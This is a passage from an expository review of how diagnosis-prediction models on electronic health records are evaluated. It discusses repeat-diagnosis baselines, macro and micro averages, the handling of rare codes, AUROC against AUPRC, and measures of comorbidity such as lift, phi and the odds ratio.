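| Patient's most frequent past codes | 71.7% |
| Doctor AI | 79.6% |

The last-visit rule did badly, probably because a typical visit in these records has only a few codes, so the rule has little to copy. But the rule based on the whole history beat both of the simpler trained models and came within eight points of Doctor AI. With ten predictions instead of 30, the gap was about the same, with 64.3% for Doctor AI and 56.6% for the rule.

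The frequency rule can only list codes that the patient already has, so all its correct predictions are repeated diagnoses. So at least roughly 72% of the diagnoses at these visits were repeats. Doctor AI could have reached 79.6% without predicting any new diagnosis, by choosing better among the old ones. It may well have predicted some new ones too, but the results table doesn't separate new diagnoses from repeated ones.

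Choi and colleagues chose recall@k because it resembles differential diagnosis, in which a doctor lists the most probable explanations for a patient's condition. The comparison is weak when most of the codes to be predicted repeat earlier diagnoses, because a doctor explaining a new symptom has to do more than remember that the patient has diabetes.

In a test on 5,800 people with more than 100 visits each, Doctor AI's recall also rose as it received more of a patient's history. Choi and colleagues suggest that a longer record helps the network estimate the patient's health, or that patients who visit often are sicker and so easier to predict. A third possibility is that a longer record contains more codes that can be repeated and leaves fewer diagnoses that would be new.

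Foresight was the first model to show a drop on new diagnoses, according to Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025) in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*. Foresight extracts disorders and other medical concepts from doctors' notes, puts them on a timeline and predicts the next one. Its scores fell when the concept was new to the patient. The scores may also be inflated, since Foresight's evaluation counted a prediction as correct if the concept appeared within a range of future visits. Rajamohan and colleagues count it only if the concept appears at the next visit.

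### Recent models against simple rules

Copying codes from a patient's earlier visits is still hard to beat. In *Risk Horizons*, Qu and Färber (2026) predicted the next visit's diagnoses, procedures and drugs for 34,775 MIMIC-IV patients. Their system uses a network of related codes to build a short list of plausible events for each patient, then ranks the list. In some versions, a large language model reorders the list but cannot add to it.

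For diagnoses, copying the last visit gave a recall@10 of 0.190. The system without a language model scored barely higher, at 0.195, and the best version with one scored 0.306. These numbers look low partly because the average visit had 16.5 diagnoses, so even ten correct predictions would cover only about 60% of them. Four of the six other sequence models in the comparison scored below copying, with recalls between 0.093 and 0.149.

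Copying did worse on a measure that gives more credit for correct predictions near the top of the list (0.303, against 0.392 for the system without a language model), as expected, because the last visit's codes have no natural ranking. But on micro-F1, which combines precision and recall over all the recorded diagnoses, procedures and drugs, copying scored 0.325 and the best method scored 0.338.

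Qu and Färber found that their system was much better at predicting events with support in the patient's history than new ones, and they describe one patient to illustrate each. The first was having chemotherapy and had stable heart disease. The system correctly predicted the heart disease, high blood pressure, long-term use of blood thinners and side effects of chemotherapy, for a diagnosis recall of 0.50. The second had chronic kidney disease and a history of cancer, and came back with broken facial bones and severe blood loss after a fall at home. The system predicted none of the diagnoses from that visit, for a recall of zero.

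No model could reasonably predict that fall from old diagnosis codes, so perfect recall on new diagnoses is not a realistic goal. The second case also shows the problem with specific codes. The system predicted "hypertensive chronic kidney disease", and the visit's diagnoses included "chronic kidney disease". The prediction counted as wrong even though the two are closely related.

#### TWICE and the documented-diagnosis rule

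Lyu and colleagues made a more direct comparison with a patient's known conditions. They trained a model called TWICE on the intensive care records of 127,332 patients at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The model treats a hospital stay as a sequence of small units called tokens, starting with basic facts about the patient and the diagnoses on the problem list. Measurements, test results and treatments follow in time order, and the diagnoses from the stay itself come last.

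The researchers make each prediction 24 hours into an intensive care stay by simulating 50 futures and counting how many include each diagnosis. They exclude most futures that end too early to show whether the diagnosis would occur.

The comparison rule uses only whether the diagnosis group is already documented for the patient. If pneumonia is on record, the rule uses as its prediction the rate at which pneumonia was coded among training patients who already had it on record. Otherwise, it uses the rate among those who did not.

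| Diagnoses tested | Measure | TWICE | Documented-diagnosis rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | AUROC | 0.717 | 0.742 |
| All | AUPRC | 0.174 | 0.141 |
| New only | AUROC | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| New only | AUPRC | 0.086 | 0.019 |

These are averages over about 116 common diagnosis groups; on rarer groups, TWICE did little better than guessing. The rule with an AUROC of 0.742 has only two possible answers per disease. For such a rule, the AUROC is the average of two percentages: the share of patients with the code whom the rule puts in the high-risk group, and the share of patients without the code whom it puts in the low-risk group. For example, if 53% of the patients who get a code already had it on record, and 95% of the others did not, the AUROC is (0.53 + 0.95) ÷ 2 = 0.74.

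On 19 other tasks, such as predicting low blood pressure or death, TWICE matched the best of 144 models trained specifically for those tasks. It may have lost to the rule here because it uses only the latest 2,048 tokens before the prediction. If a patient has many measurements, the list of old diagnoses at the start of the sequence could fall outside that limit, whereas the rule always has the full list.

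TWICE did better on AUPRC, which depends heavily on the patients at the top of the ranking. The rule gives the same probability to everyone with a documented disease, so it cannot rank them by how likely they are to have it coded again. TWICE can use information from the current stay to rank them.

The results on new diagnoses are the most informative, because the rule can do no better than chance on them. TWICE's AUROC of 0.693 shows that it does more than copy earlier diagnoses. But after a full day of intensive care, TWICE predicts the codes for that same stay, so many of the "new" diagnoses were probably illnesses that the patient already had.

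#### How language models repeat the record

The difference in performance between repeating an old diagnosis and predicting a new one is largest for language models that receive the patient's history as text. *EviCare* tested several models on MIMIC-III using the same categories. The trained models had only 5% of the training data, which put them at a disadvantage.

| Model | Precision@10, all diagnoses | Precision@10, new diagnoses |
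|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (general language model) | 47.0% | 2.8% |
| RETAIN (recurrent network) | 38.7% | 16.4% |
| CGL (uses links between diagnoses) | 39.0% | 20.4% |
| BoxLM (uses groups of related diagnoses) | 45.4% | 16.5% |
| EviCare (Qwen3 guided by BoxLM) | 51.7% | 24.4% |

Qwen3 beats the three trained models when scored on all diagnoses, but it is far behind them on new diagnoses, with about a sixth of BoxLM's precision. Someone who chose a model by its overall score would pick Qwen3 over CGL, even though CGL is about seven times as precise on new diagnoses.

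EviCare combines the two kinds of model. BoxLM first produces a list of likely diagnoses, and EviCare ranks the patient's old diagnoses by how strongly BoxLM predicts them. For each new candidate, EviCare finds the old diagnosis that most often occurs in the same patients. For example, it might give the language model the link between conduction disorders and the patient's heart rhythm problem. The language model then ranks the candidates.

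Adding these steps one at a time raised Qwen3's precision on new diagnoses from 2.8% to 12.1% with the candidate list, 14.3% with the ranked history and 24.4% with the links between diagnoses. Some of the first increase may come from deleting the known diagnoses, which stops the language model from filling its answer with them. The last step raised precision on new diagnoses the most but slightly lowered it on all diagnoses, from 52.6% to 51.7%. The benefit was smaller on MIMIC-IV, where EviCare's precision on new diagnoses was 16.9%, compared with 15.1% for BoxLM alone.

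### How RAVEN discourages repetition

Gao and colleagues tried to fix the problem during training. RAVEN's vocabulary has 42,337 items, including diagnoses, drugs, test results and demographic details. The model gives each item a probability of appearing at the next visit.

Training compares these probabilities with the contents of the next visit. If an item was present and the model gave it probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1. If the item was absent, the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*). Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. Because so many codes in the data are repeated, the model can reduce it largely by learning to repeat earlier codes.

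RAVEN's remedy is to multiply the penalty for each item that was present by a weight:

weight = max(λ^*c*, minimum weight)

*c* is the number of times the item has already appeared in the patient's history, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose. A new diagnosis has *c* = 0, so its weight is 1. With λ = 0.5, the weight halves with each earlier occurrence, down to the minimum. With λ = 1, all items have equal weight, so the remedy has no effect.

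The table applies λ = 0.5 to the woman's third visit, using the transformer's probabilities for her and assuming a minimum weight below 0.25.

| Diagnosis at visit 3 | Earlier occurrences | Weight | Probability | Ordinary penalty | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Diabetes | 2 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Chronic coronary disease | 1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
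| Heart failure | 0 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Heart rhythm disorder | 0 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |

The three repeated diagnoses make up 22% of the ordinary penalty for these codes but only 9% of the weighted penalty. The effect is stronger in longer records. RAVEN's patients had a median of 21 visits, and without a minimum weight, a code that has appeared ten times would have a weight of about 0.001.

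The weighting also makes the model give repeated diagnoses probabilities that are too low, because it shrinks the penalty for missing a repeated diagnosis but not the penalty for predicting one that does not appear. If a code with weight *w* has a true probability of *p*, the expected penalty is smallest when the model predicts *wp* ÷ (*wp* + 1 − *p*). For a disease that has appeared twice and has an 80% chance of appearing again, that is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2), or 50%. Some repeated diagnoses will then rank below new ones, as intended, but overall scores will get worse.

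### The on-time ratio and what it misses

To check whether the remedy works, Gao and colleagues measure how often the model predicts a disease before or at its first appearance in the record. They set a probability threshold for each disease and note the first time that a patient's prediction exceeds it. The on-time ratio is:

on-time ratio = patients correctly flagged at or before the first recorded diagnosis ÷ all patients who develop the disease

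The calculation leaves out patients who already had the disease at their first visit, because the model needs at least one earlier visit to make a prediction.

Suppose 100 patients develop heart failure. The model flags 60 of them at some point, but only 24 by the time of their first diagnosis. It flags the other 36 later, when it could simply be repeating a diagnosis already in the record. The on-time ratio is 24/100, or 0.24. Rajamohan and colleagues, describing an earlier version of the model, divided by the 60 flagged patients, which would give 0.40. A model can score higher on that older formula by missing patients. If it flagged only ten of the 100, all on time, it would score 1.0 on the older formula and 0.10 on the newer one. Gao and colleagues give the newer formula in their methods but describe the older one in their results, so it isn't clear which formula their published ratios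 use.

Down-weighting repeats more strongly improved the ratio. For heart attack, the ratio nearly doubled when λ went from 1 to 0.25, and the gains were similar for knee osteoarthritis, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). But AUPRC over all events, including repeats, tended to fall. Rajamohan and colleagues had found the same trade-off for dementia and pancreatic cancer: more predictions were on time, but overall precision and recall were lower. Both teams chose a middle setting of 0.5.

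The on-time ratio doesn't count false alarms, because it includes only patients who develop the disease. A model that flagged everyone for heart failure at the first opportunity would score 1.0. The ratio also counts a flag at the visit where the doctor makes the diagnosis the same as one five years earlier, although the later flag is of little use as a warning.

A higher ratio may not mean that the model has become better at predicting who will fall ill. The researchers set each threshold to give the best balance of precision and recall on the validation patients. If the evaluation includes many easy repeats with high probabilities, the best threshold is likely to be high, and first diagnoses with lower probabilities will fall below it. Down-weighting repeats lowers their probabilities, which could lower the threshold and let more first diagnoses through, even if the ranking of patients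 did not change.

A better test removes repeats altogether. In RAVEN's main evaluation, Gao and colleagues excluded every case where the disease was already in the patient's input history. They also excluded diagnoses in the first year after the prediction, since doctors might already have been investigating them. The remedy helped only a little on these first diagnoses.

| Time ahead | Average AUROC, no down-weighting (λ = 1) | Average AUROC, λ = 0.5 |
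|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.772 | 0.780 |
| 5 years | 0.751 | 0.752 |

At two years, AUROC rose by 0.017 to 0.020 for dementia, knee osteoarthritis and heart attack, but hardly changed for heart failure and COPD. Down-weighting didn't consistently help at another hospital either. Among patients at Stanford, the version of RAVEN with no down-weighting had the highest AUROC on four of six first-diagnosis tasks. Two of those four had only about 20 positive cases each, so the comparison is uncertain.

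Even so, RAVEN's predictions of first diagnoses contain useful information. The 5% of cases with the highest predicted risk included 37% of all new heart failure within two years. Only 1.1% of cases had that outcome, so if those 5% were flagged, about one flag in twelve would be correct. Whether this is good enough depends on what doctors do with a flag, and can't be judged from the on-time ratio.

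### When predicting a repeat is useful

Predicting a repeated diagnosis can still be useful. Choi and colleagues hoped that a model could anticipate a patient's condition at the next visit and show the doctor the relevant information in advance. For that purpose, it is very important to predict whether the patient's diabetes and heart disease will need attention again, even though both are already known.

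Predicting which old diagnoses will return is also harder than copying all of them. *EviCare* describes a language model that predicted a clotting and bleeding disorder because it had appeared at earlier visits, although the condition is usually acute and unlikely to persist. A good model would learn that diabetes generally persists and pneumonia generally clears up. Gao and colleagues want to extend their work to remission and response to treatment, where it can be as important to predict that an old code will disappear as that a new one will appear.

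Predicting repeat diagnoses could also help with record-keeping, since coders sometimes leave out chronic conditions. If a patient's high blood pressure is recorded at ten visits but missing from the eleventh, a model that predicts it could prompt someone to check. Down-weighting repeats would make a model worse at this task.

For any of these uses, a model still has to beat the simple rule that does the same job. Copying the diagnosis codes from the last visit requires no training. In Qu and Färber's tests, it took about a thousandth of a second per prediction, compared with about six or seven seconds for the versions of their system that used a language model.

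## Common codes, rare codes and what an average hides

A model can also score well by concentrating on common diagnoses. In most records, a few conditions such as high blood pressure account for a large share of the diagnosis codes, while thousands of others each appear in a handful of patients. A score averaged over every code entered can therefore be high even if the model never predicts a rare disease.

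### How uneven the codes are

Of the distinct codes that Bai and colleagues counted in MIMIC-III, 3,110 (45%) occurred fewer than five times. Most categories are still rare when the codes are cut to three digits. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Data Gaps of Rare Conditions in ICU*, counted 587 three-digit categories in the same dataset, and 383 of them (65%) each affected fewer than one patient in 2,000, or at most 23 of the 46,520 patients.

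Alon, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosis Prevalence vs. Efficacy in Machine-learning Based Diagnostic Decision Support*, measured how models' scores change as the set of possible diagnoses grows to include rarer ones. They trained models to identify the primary diagnosis of a MIMIC-III admission (the first code on its list), starting with the 50 most common primary diagnoses and working up to 1,000. They scored the models using F1, calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either precision or recall is low.

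| Primary diagnoses included | Adult admissions covered | Share of all adult admissions | Average F1 of the best type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27,615 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 100 | 34,720 | 63% | 0.17 |
| 200 | 40,293 | 74% | 0.09 |
| 500 | 47,031 | 86% | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 50,905 | 93% | 0.03 |

Half of all admissions have one of 50 primary diagnoses. The last 500 diagnoses in the table account for 3,874 admissions, an average of fewer than eight each, and a fifth of those admissions went into the test set.

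F1 drops partly because the task gets harder. A random guess is right one time in 50 in the first row and one time in 1,000 in the last. The lack of training examples also matters. Among the 50 most common diagnoses, the six with the fewest training admissions all had an F1 of zero, and only six scored above 0.50. These scores were low despite label leakage, since the models' inputs included other diagnosis codes from the same stay.

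### Macro and micro averages

There are two main ways to combine the scores of many codes, and *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the standard definitions. A macro average calculates the score for each code separately and then takes the mean, so every code counts equally. A micro average first pools the predictions for all codes, so every recorded diagnosis counts equally. For recall, with *C* codes:

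macro recall = (recall on code 1 + … + recall on code *C*) ÷ *C*

micro recall = correct predictions for all codes ÷ recorded diagnoses for all codes

The invented example below has 1,000 recorded diagnoses. The model never predicts lupus, an autoimmune disease, or celiac disease, an immune reaction to gluten.

| Code | Times recorded | Correctly predicted | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 500 | 450 | 0.90 |
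| Diabetes | 300 | 240 | 0.80 |
| Heart failure | 190 | 133 | 0.70 |
| Lupus | 5 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Celiac disease | 5 | 0 | 0.00 |
| **Micro average** | 1,000 | 823 | **0.82** |
| **Macro average** | | | **0.48** |

If the model learned to predict all ten cases of the two rare diseases, its micro recall would rise only from 0.82 to 0.83, while its macro recall would rise from 0.48 to 0.88. A developer who looks only at the micro average has almost no reason to work on rare diseases. Yet micro-F1 is the standard measure for automatic coding systems, according to *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2026).

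Some papers report an average of the codes' scores, weighted by how often each code occurs. Common codes then dominate again, and weighted recall is identical to micro-averaged recall. Recall@k averaged over visits has a similar bias, because most codes at a typical visit are common.

Averaging per disease instead of per case can even reverse a finding. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested how often AI systems ranked the right rare disease first. On the less rare diseases in the test, language models were right in about 40% of cases, but their average per disease was about 10%, because a few well-known diseases supplied many of the cases. A retrieval system in the same study scored lower on the rarest diseases than on the less rare ones when averaged per case (25.6% versus 31.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant), but higher when averaged per disease (23.3% versus 12.7%).

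A macro average gives a code with one test case the same weight as a code with 500. Recall for the code with one case can only be 0 or 1, so a few lucky or unlucky predictions on such codes can move the average a long way.

### Why a good AUROC can come with mostly false alarms

AUROC has a different problem with rare diseases. It depends on how the model ranks patients who get the disease against patients who don't, not on how many patients are in each group.

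Suppose a model is tested on a common disease and a rare one, and for each it flags 50% of the people who will get the disease and 5% of those who won't. If 20,000 of 100,000 people get the common disease, the model flags 10,000 of them and 4,000 others, so 71% of the flags are correct. If only 150 people get the rare disease, the model flags 75 of them and about 4,990 others, so 1.5% of the flags are correct. AUROC is calculated from those two flagging rates at every threshold, so it can be identical for both diseases.

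RAVEN's predictions of pancreatic cancer are a real example, with an AUROC of 0.693 and an AUPRC of 0.002 at two years. Gao and colleagues also report what would happen if doctors acted on the five-year predictions. The table converts their published rates into counts per 100,000 prediction windows. A prediction window is one patient's history up to a certain date and the years that follow. About 150 in every 100,000 windows were followed by pancreatic cancer. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct.

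| Windows flagged | Followed by pancreatic cancer | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Share of all cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 9 | 991 | 0.86% | 6% |
| 5,000 (5%) | 21 | 4,979 | 0.42% | 14% |

The highest-risk 1% had almost six times the average rate of pancreatic cancer, so the ranking is informative. It might help researchers choose people for a screening study. But a doctor who ordered a scan for every flag in the first row would order 991 scans for people without the disease and still miss 141 of the 150 cases.

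Other models did worse. At two years, a model the researchers trained specifically to predict pancreatic cancer had an AUROC of 0.607, and the three simulation-based models scored between 0.494 and 0.502, no better than guessing. Simulation is poorly suited to such a rare disease because most patients get an estimated risk of zero, so the model can't rank them.

### Too few cases to test

Ma and colleagues had 7,499 MIMIC-III patients with at least two visits and put 15% of them, about 1,125 people, in the test set. A code recorded for one patient in 1,000 would have about one case among them, and roughly a one in three chance of having none. With a single case, the model's recall on that code is either 0% or 100%, and neither figure is much evidence of how it would do on the next patient.

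Measuring a recall of about 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 cases. For this code, that would require about 96,000 test patients.

Researchers lose the benefit of a large dataset if they use only a small sample of it. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* started with 79,393 suitable MIMIC-IV patients but used a sample of 10,000, of whom 2,000 were for testing. A code that occurs in one in 1,000 patients would have about two cases in that test set. It would have about 16 if the researchers had used all the suitable patients and kept the same proportion for testing. Many diagnoses in the test set never appeared in the training records, so a model that learns only from those records has no basis for predicting them.

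Gao and colleagues tested whether RAVEN could predict first diagnoses in the year after a hospital stay, using EHRSHOT, a public benchmark of patient records from Stanford. The results for rare diagnoses are uncertain because only 20 of the test cases were positive for lupus and 21 for celiac disease.

| Disease | Positive cases | RAVEN's AUROC (best version) | 95% confidence interval | Best model trained on Stanford data |
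|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lupus | 20 | 0.763 | 0.661 to 0.872 | 0.793 |
| Celiac disease | 21 | 0.672 | 0.523 to 0.777 | 0.758 |

For celiac disease, the interval runs from almost no better than guessing to fairly good. The best Stanford-trained model's score falls within RAVEN's interval for both diseases, so these results don't clearly show which model is better.

### How rare codes disappear before the test

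Researchers often remove rare codes before they calculate any score. Some set a minimum frequency, such as Bai and colleagues' five occurrences, and others keep only the most common codes. *ShifaMind* (2026), which assigns codes to hospital notes, uses the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-IV and divides them into "head", "mid" and "tail". Even the rarest code in the "tail", for a raised white blood cell count, appears in 9,435 of 113,918 admissions (8%), so a good score on that group is not evidence of how well a model handles rare diseases.

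Rare codes can also be missing from a model's vocabulary, the list of items it can take in and produce. In TWICE, the simulation-based model of intensive care stays, a diagnosis code generally needs to occur in at least 0.5% of training patients, or about 637 people, to keep its full detail. Lyu and colleagues replace a rarer code with its three-character ICD-10 category, or with a single shared "other" item if that category is also too rare. A diagnosis grouped under "other" can't appear by name in the futures TWICE simulates, however likely it is for a particular patient.

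The researchers classed a diagnosis group as rare if they expected fewer than 50 cases among the test stays. For 264 of the 333 rare groups, TWICE could not represent any of the recorded diagnoses. Every patient therefore received the same probability for such a group, its rate in the training data, which makes the AUROC exactly 0.5. The researchers did not score another 70 groups, which had fewer than ten training cases.

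| Rare groups | Measure | TWICE | Documented-diagnosis rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All diagnoses (293 groups) | AUROC | 0.515 | 0.776 |
| All diagnoses (293 groups) | AUPRC | 0.007 | 0.091 |
| New diagnoses only (233 groups) | AUROC | 0.514 | 0.500 |
| New diagnoses only (233 groups) | AUPRC | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The simple rule, which checks only whether the patient already has the diagnosis on record, does far better when all diagnoses are counted. This is partly because 57% of the rare diagnoses at discharge were already on record. On new diagnoses alone, both methods are close to guessing.

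TWICE's average of 0.515 covers both disease groups that the model could represent and groups that it could not. If all the groups it could not represent scored 0.5, the others must average between about 0.56 and 0.65, depending on how many of the 293 scored groups they make up. The model may therefore have learned a little about the rare diseases it could represent.

### The case for grouping codes

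Merging codes into broader groups also removes rare codes from the results, but there are good reasons to do it. Ma and colleagues merged 4,880 codes into 171 categories, about 29 codes in each, and argue that this makes training faster and predictions better while keeping enough detail. Merging also pools test cases. If 20 related codes have five test cases each, researchers can't reliably measure how well a model predicts any one of them, but they can measure how well it predicts the whole group, which has 100 cases.

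Grouping also removes distinctions that may reflect coders' choices more than patients' conditions. With a broad kidney disease category, for example, Qu and Färber's system would have received credit for its near miss on chronic kidney disease.

The drawback is that a group's score works like a micro average of the codes inside it. For example, a group might contain 95 cases of a common disease and five of a rare one that needs different treatment. A model that finds 90 of the common cases and none of the rare ones has a recall of 0.90 on the group. A macro average over groups doesn't reveal this failure, because the rare disease no longer has its own score.

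Broad categories can also lose information needed for prediction. When Lyu and colleagues used three-character categories instead of full codes in TWICE's simulated futures, the model's average AUROC on common diagnosis groups fell from 0.717 to 0.648. Many of these groups depend on the characters after the third.

One compromise is to keep detailed codes in the model and combine them only when scoring, as RAVEN does when it adds up the evidence for all the codes that define a disease. Researchers can then choose groups that suit the medical decision and still check the detailed codes that have enough cases.

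### Scores by frequency band

Separate scores for common and rare codes show much of what an average hides. Ma and colleagues ranked their 171 categories by frequency in the training data and divided them into four bands. The models they tested included GRAM, an early attempt to improve predictions for rare codes. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues had introduced it three years earlier in *GRAM* (2016).

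Across all categories, the three best existing models were almost tied. The share of recorded diagnoses among their top 20 predictions was 0.711 for a plain network and 0.713 for both RETAIN (a recurrent network) and GRAM. But in the rarest band, the plain network and RETAIN got no diagnoses right, while GRAM had the highest accuracy of the six existing models. In the most common band, all the models did about equally well.

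TWICE's scores for new diagnoses were also higher in the more frequent of its "common" groups. The average AUROC was 0.725 in the 68 groups with at least 50 test cases and 0.647 in the 47 groups with fewer.

Most of the recent results broken down by code frequency come from medical coding, in which a model assigns codes to a note that already describes the patient's diagnoses. This should be easier than predicting the codes of a future visit, but scores still drop sharply for rare codes. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) gives results for MIMIC-IV with ordinary ICD-10 codes and with "semantic IDs", which build each code from smaller pieces that related codes can share. F1 scores are percentages.

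| Occurrences in training | Number of codes | Micro-F1, ordinary codes | Micro-F1, semantic IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 444 | 60.75 | 63.24 |
| 101 to 500 | 887 | 37.66 | 41.73 |
| 51 to 100 | 760 | 25.33 | 29.12 |
| 11 to 50 | 2,711 | 16.01 | 19.03 |
| 1 to 10 | 11,279 | 3.53 | 4.15 |

About 70% of the codes are in the last row, where the model almost always fails. *Code Like Humans* (2025) cites earlier research in which a code's F1 rose with its frequency up to about 100 training examples and then levelled off. In this table, scores keep rising well beyond 100, so there may be no single number of examples that is enough in every case.

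Relative gains can make progress on rare codes look larger than it is. *MERLIN-DDx* (2026) trained language models to reason about diagnoses, using data in which 153 common codes made up 82.8% of all occurrences. For one model, training raised the F1 score on the rarest codes fourfold, from 0.9 to 3.6 out of 100, but the model still gets nearly all of these diagnoses wrong. The largest model reached 9.6 on the rarest codes and 40.1 on common ones.

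Frequency bands are hard to compare between papers because papers define "rare" differently. In *MERLIN-DDx*, the rarest codes have fewer than ten training examples. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, set the limit at 100. They count a missed diagnosis in the band of the missed code, and a false alarm (a predicted code that isn't in the record) in the band of the predicted code.

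### What has helped with rare codes

GRAM uses the hierarchy of diagnosis codes. A neural network represents each code as a vector, a list of numbers that it learns from patients who have the code. With only a few such patients, the vector is unreliable. GRAM therefore represents a code as a weighted mixture of its own vector and those of the broader categories above it:

final vector = *w*₁ × code's own vector + *w*₂ × parent's vector + *w*₃ × grandparent's vector + …

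The network learns the weights during training, and they add up to 1. For a rare form of heart failure, it can put most of the weight on the vector for heart failure in general, which it has learned from many more patients. Ma and colleagues found that GRAM scored best of the existing models in every band except the most common, but they warn that its performance depends heavily on the hierarchy.

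ICD-9 puts chronic diastolic heart failure (428.32) and rheumatic heart failure (398.91) in different parts of its hierarchy. Ma and colleagues instead built each code's vector from the words of its description, so two codes whose descriptions contain "heart failure" start out similar. With these vectors, the plain network and RETAIN made their first correct predictions in the rarest band. Their overall accuracy rose by only about 0.01, so the average alone would have made the improvement look trivial.

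Medical knowledge has also helped models assign codes to clinical notes. *CoLa-ICD* (2026) used it to raise micro-F1 on codes with one to ten training examples in MIMIC-III from 0.132 to 0.194. Yock and colleagues found a much larger effect when a language model could consult official coding rules. A conventional trained model scored 0.227 on rare codes and 0.656 on common ones, while a system using Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.560 and 0.607. The same system with GPT-5.2 scored only 0.341 on rare codes. This approach will probably help less with forecasting, because a note often names the disease to be coded, while a patient's past visits may not mention a disease that appears later.

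*Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* trains a language model by having it make 16 attempts, each predicting one diagnosis from the next visit. If every correct attempt earned one point, the model could earn all 16 by repeating one correct diagnosis, such as high blood pressure. The researchers instead divide the point for a correct diagnosis by the number of attempts that gave it. If 12 attempts correctly predict high blood pressure and four correctly predict heart failure, each diagnosis earns one point in total.

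On MIMIC-III, recall@30 was 39.5% before any reward training, 34.7% with the ordinary reward and 40.3% with the new one. Training the model directly on the correct diagnoses that its attempts might miss raised recall to 46.0%. After 100 steps of training, the 16 attempts contained an average of 2.89 different correct diagnoses with the new reward and 1.52 with the ordinary one.

The study doesn't report scores by code frequency, so its gain on rare codes is unknown. Its two measures, recall@k and weighted F1, depend mainly on common codes, and the reward is higher for predicting different diagnoses, whether or not they are rare. A model that learned to add heart failure and diabetes to its predictions of high blood pressure would score higher even if it never predicted a rare disease such as lupus.

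## What counts as a comorbidity pattern, and how it is measured

Recall, AUROC and the other scores described so far evaluate each predicted diagnosis separately. Comorbidity involves combinations of diseases, so researchers must measure which diseases go together in real patients before they can test whether a model has learned these patterns. "Go together" can mean at least five things.

| Claim about high blood pressure and high cholesterol | Evidence needed |
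|---|---|
| A patient has both codes | One patient's record |
| More patients have both codes than chance would produce | Counts from a whole population |
| The excess remains among people of the same age and sex | Separate counts for each group, or matched comparison patients |
| One code usually comes before the other | Dated records covering many years |
| The two diseases have a common cause | Genetic, experimental or other evidence from outside the code list |

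A comorbidity pattern is a set or sequence of conditions that occur together more often than expected from how common each one is. Many people have two common conditions by coincidence, so finding both codes in one record is not evidence of a link. A pattern may still disappear after adjustment for age, and it may have no biological explanation.

### Comorbidity, multimorbidity and summary scores

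The physician Alvan Feinstein introduced the word "comorbidity" in 1970 for any additional disease in a patient who has the disease under study, known as the index disease. In a study of diabetes, for example, the invented woman's heart failure is a comorbidity. A common definition of multimorbidity, which *Adoption of Clinical Decision Support in Multimorbidity* quotes, is two or more chronic conditions in one person, none of them necessarily more central than the others.

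Published definitions of comorbidity differ on whether the diseases must be associated. *The coexistence of terms to describe the presence of multiple concurrent diseases* lists one definition that requires two diseases to occur together more often than expected by chance, and another that requires only that a patient have more than one condition. A claim that a model "captures comorbidity" could therefore mean only that it predicts more than one condition for the same patient.

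The Charlson and Elixhauser scores measure a patient's total burden of disease. The Charlson index, from 1987, gives points to 19 conditions according to how much each raises the risk of death. Diabetes, a past heart attack and heart failure count one point each, and cancer that has spread counts six. The invented woman has three points at her third visit. A man with dementia, a stomach ulcer and chronic lung disease also has three, although he has none of her diseases. The Elixhauser list, from 1998, covers 30 conditions, including high blood pressure and heart rhythm disorders, which the Charlson index leaves out, and researchers often combine them into a single score.

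These scores help predict deaths and costs, but they contain no information about which diseases tend to occur together. *Clustering Diagnoses From 58 Million Patient Visits in Finland* (Fränti, Sieranoja and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which a simple count of the groups of diagnoses each patient had, combined with measures such as the number of prescriptions, predicted future costs better than either score.

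### Lift, phi and the odds ratio

Suppose that *a* of *N* patients have one disease, *b* have another and *c* have both. If the diseases were independent, about *ab* ÷ *N* patients would have both. Lift is the observed number divided by this expected number:

lift = *cN* ÷ *ab*

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It is 0 for independent diseases and 1 if exactly the same patients have both:

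phi = (*cN* − *ab*) ÷ √(*ab*(*N* − *a*)(*N* − *b*))

The odds ratio compares the odds of having the second disease among patients with and without the first:

odds ratio = (number with both × number with neither) ÷ (number with only the first × number with only the second)

The table applies all three to an invented population of 10,000 patients.

| Pair | Expected with both | Observed with both | Lift | Phi | Odds ratio |
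|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure (5,000 patients) and high cholesterol (4,000) | 2,000 | 2,600 | 1.3 | 0.24 | 2.8 |
| Two rare diseases (20 and 30 patients) | 0.06 | 3 | 50 | 0.12 | 65 |

The rare pair has a much stronger association than the common pair when measured by lift or the odds ratio, but a weaker one when measured by phi. A ranking of the "strongest comorbidities" therefore depends on the measure as well as on the patients.

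The lift of 50 comes from only three patients and would fall to 33 if one of their codes were wrong. High lifts can also arise by chance when researchers test many pairs. Two independent diseases this rare would have three or more patients in common about once in 29,000 tries. But 1,000 such diseases form 499,500 pairs, so about 17 pairs would reach a lift of at least 50 by chance.

Phi has the opposite weakness: it can understate the link between a rare disease and a common one. Suppose all 20 patients with one of the rare diseases also had high blood pressure. This would be the largest possible overlap, but phi would be only 0.04 because most people with high blood pressure would not have the rare disease.

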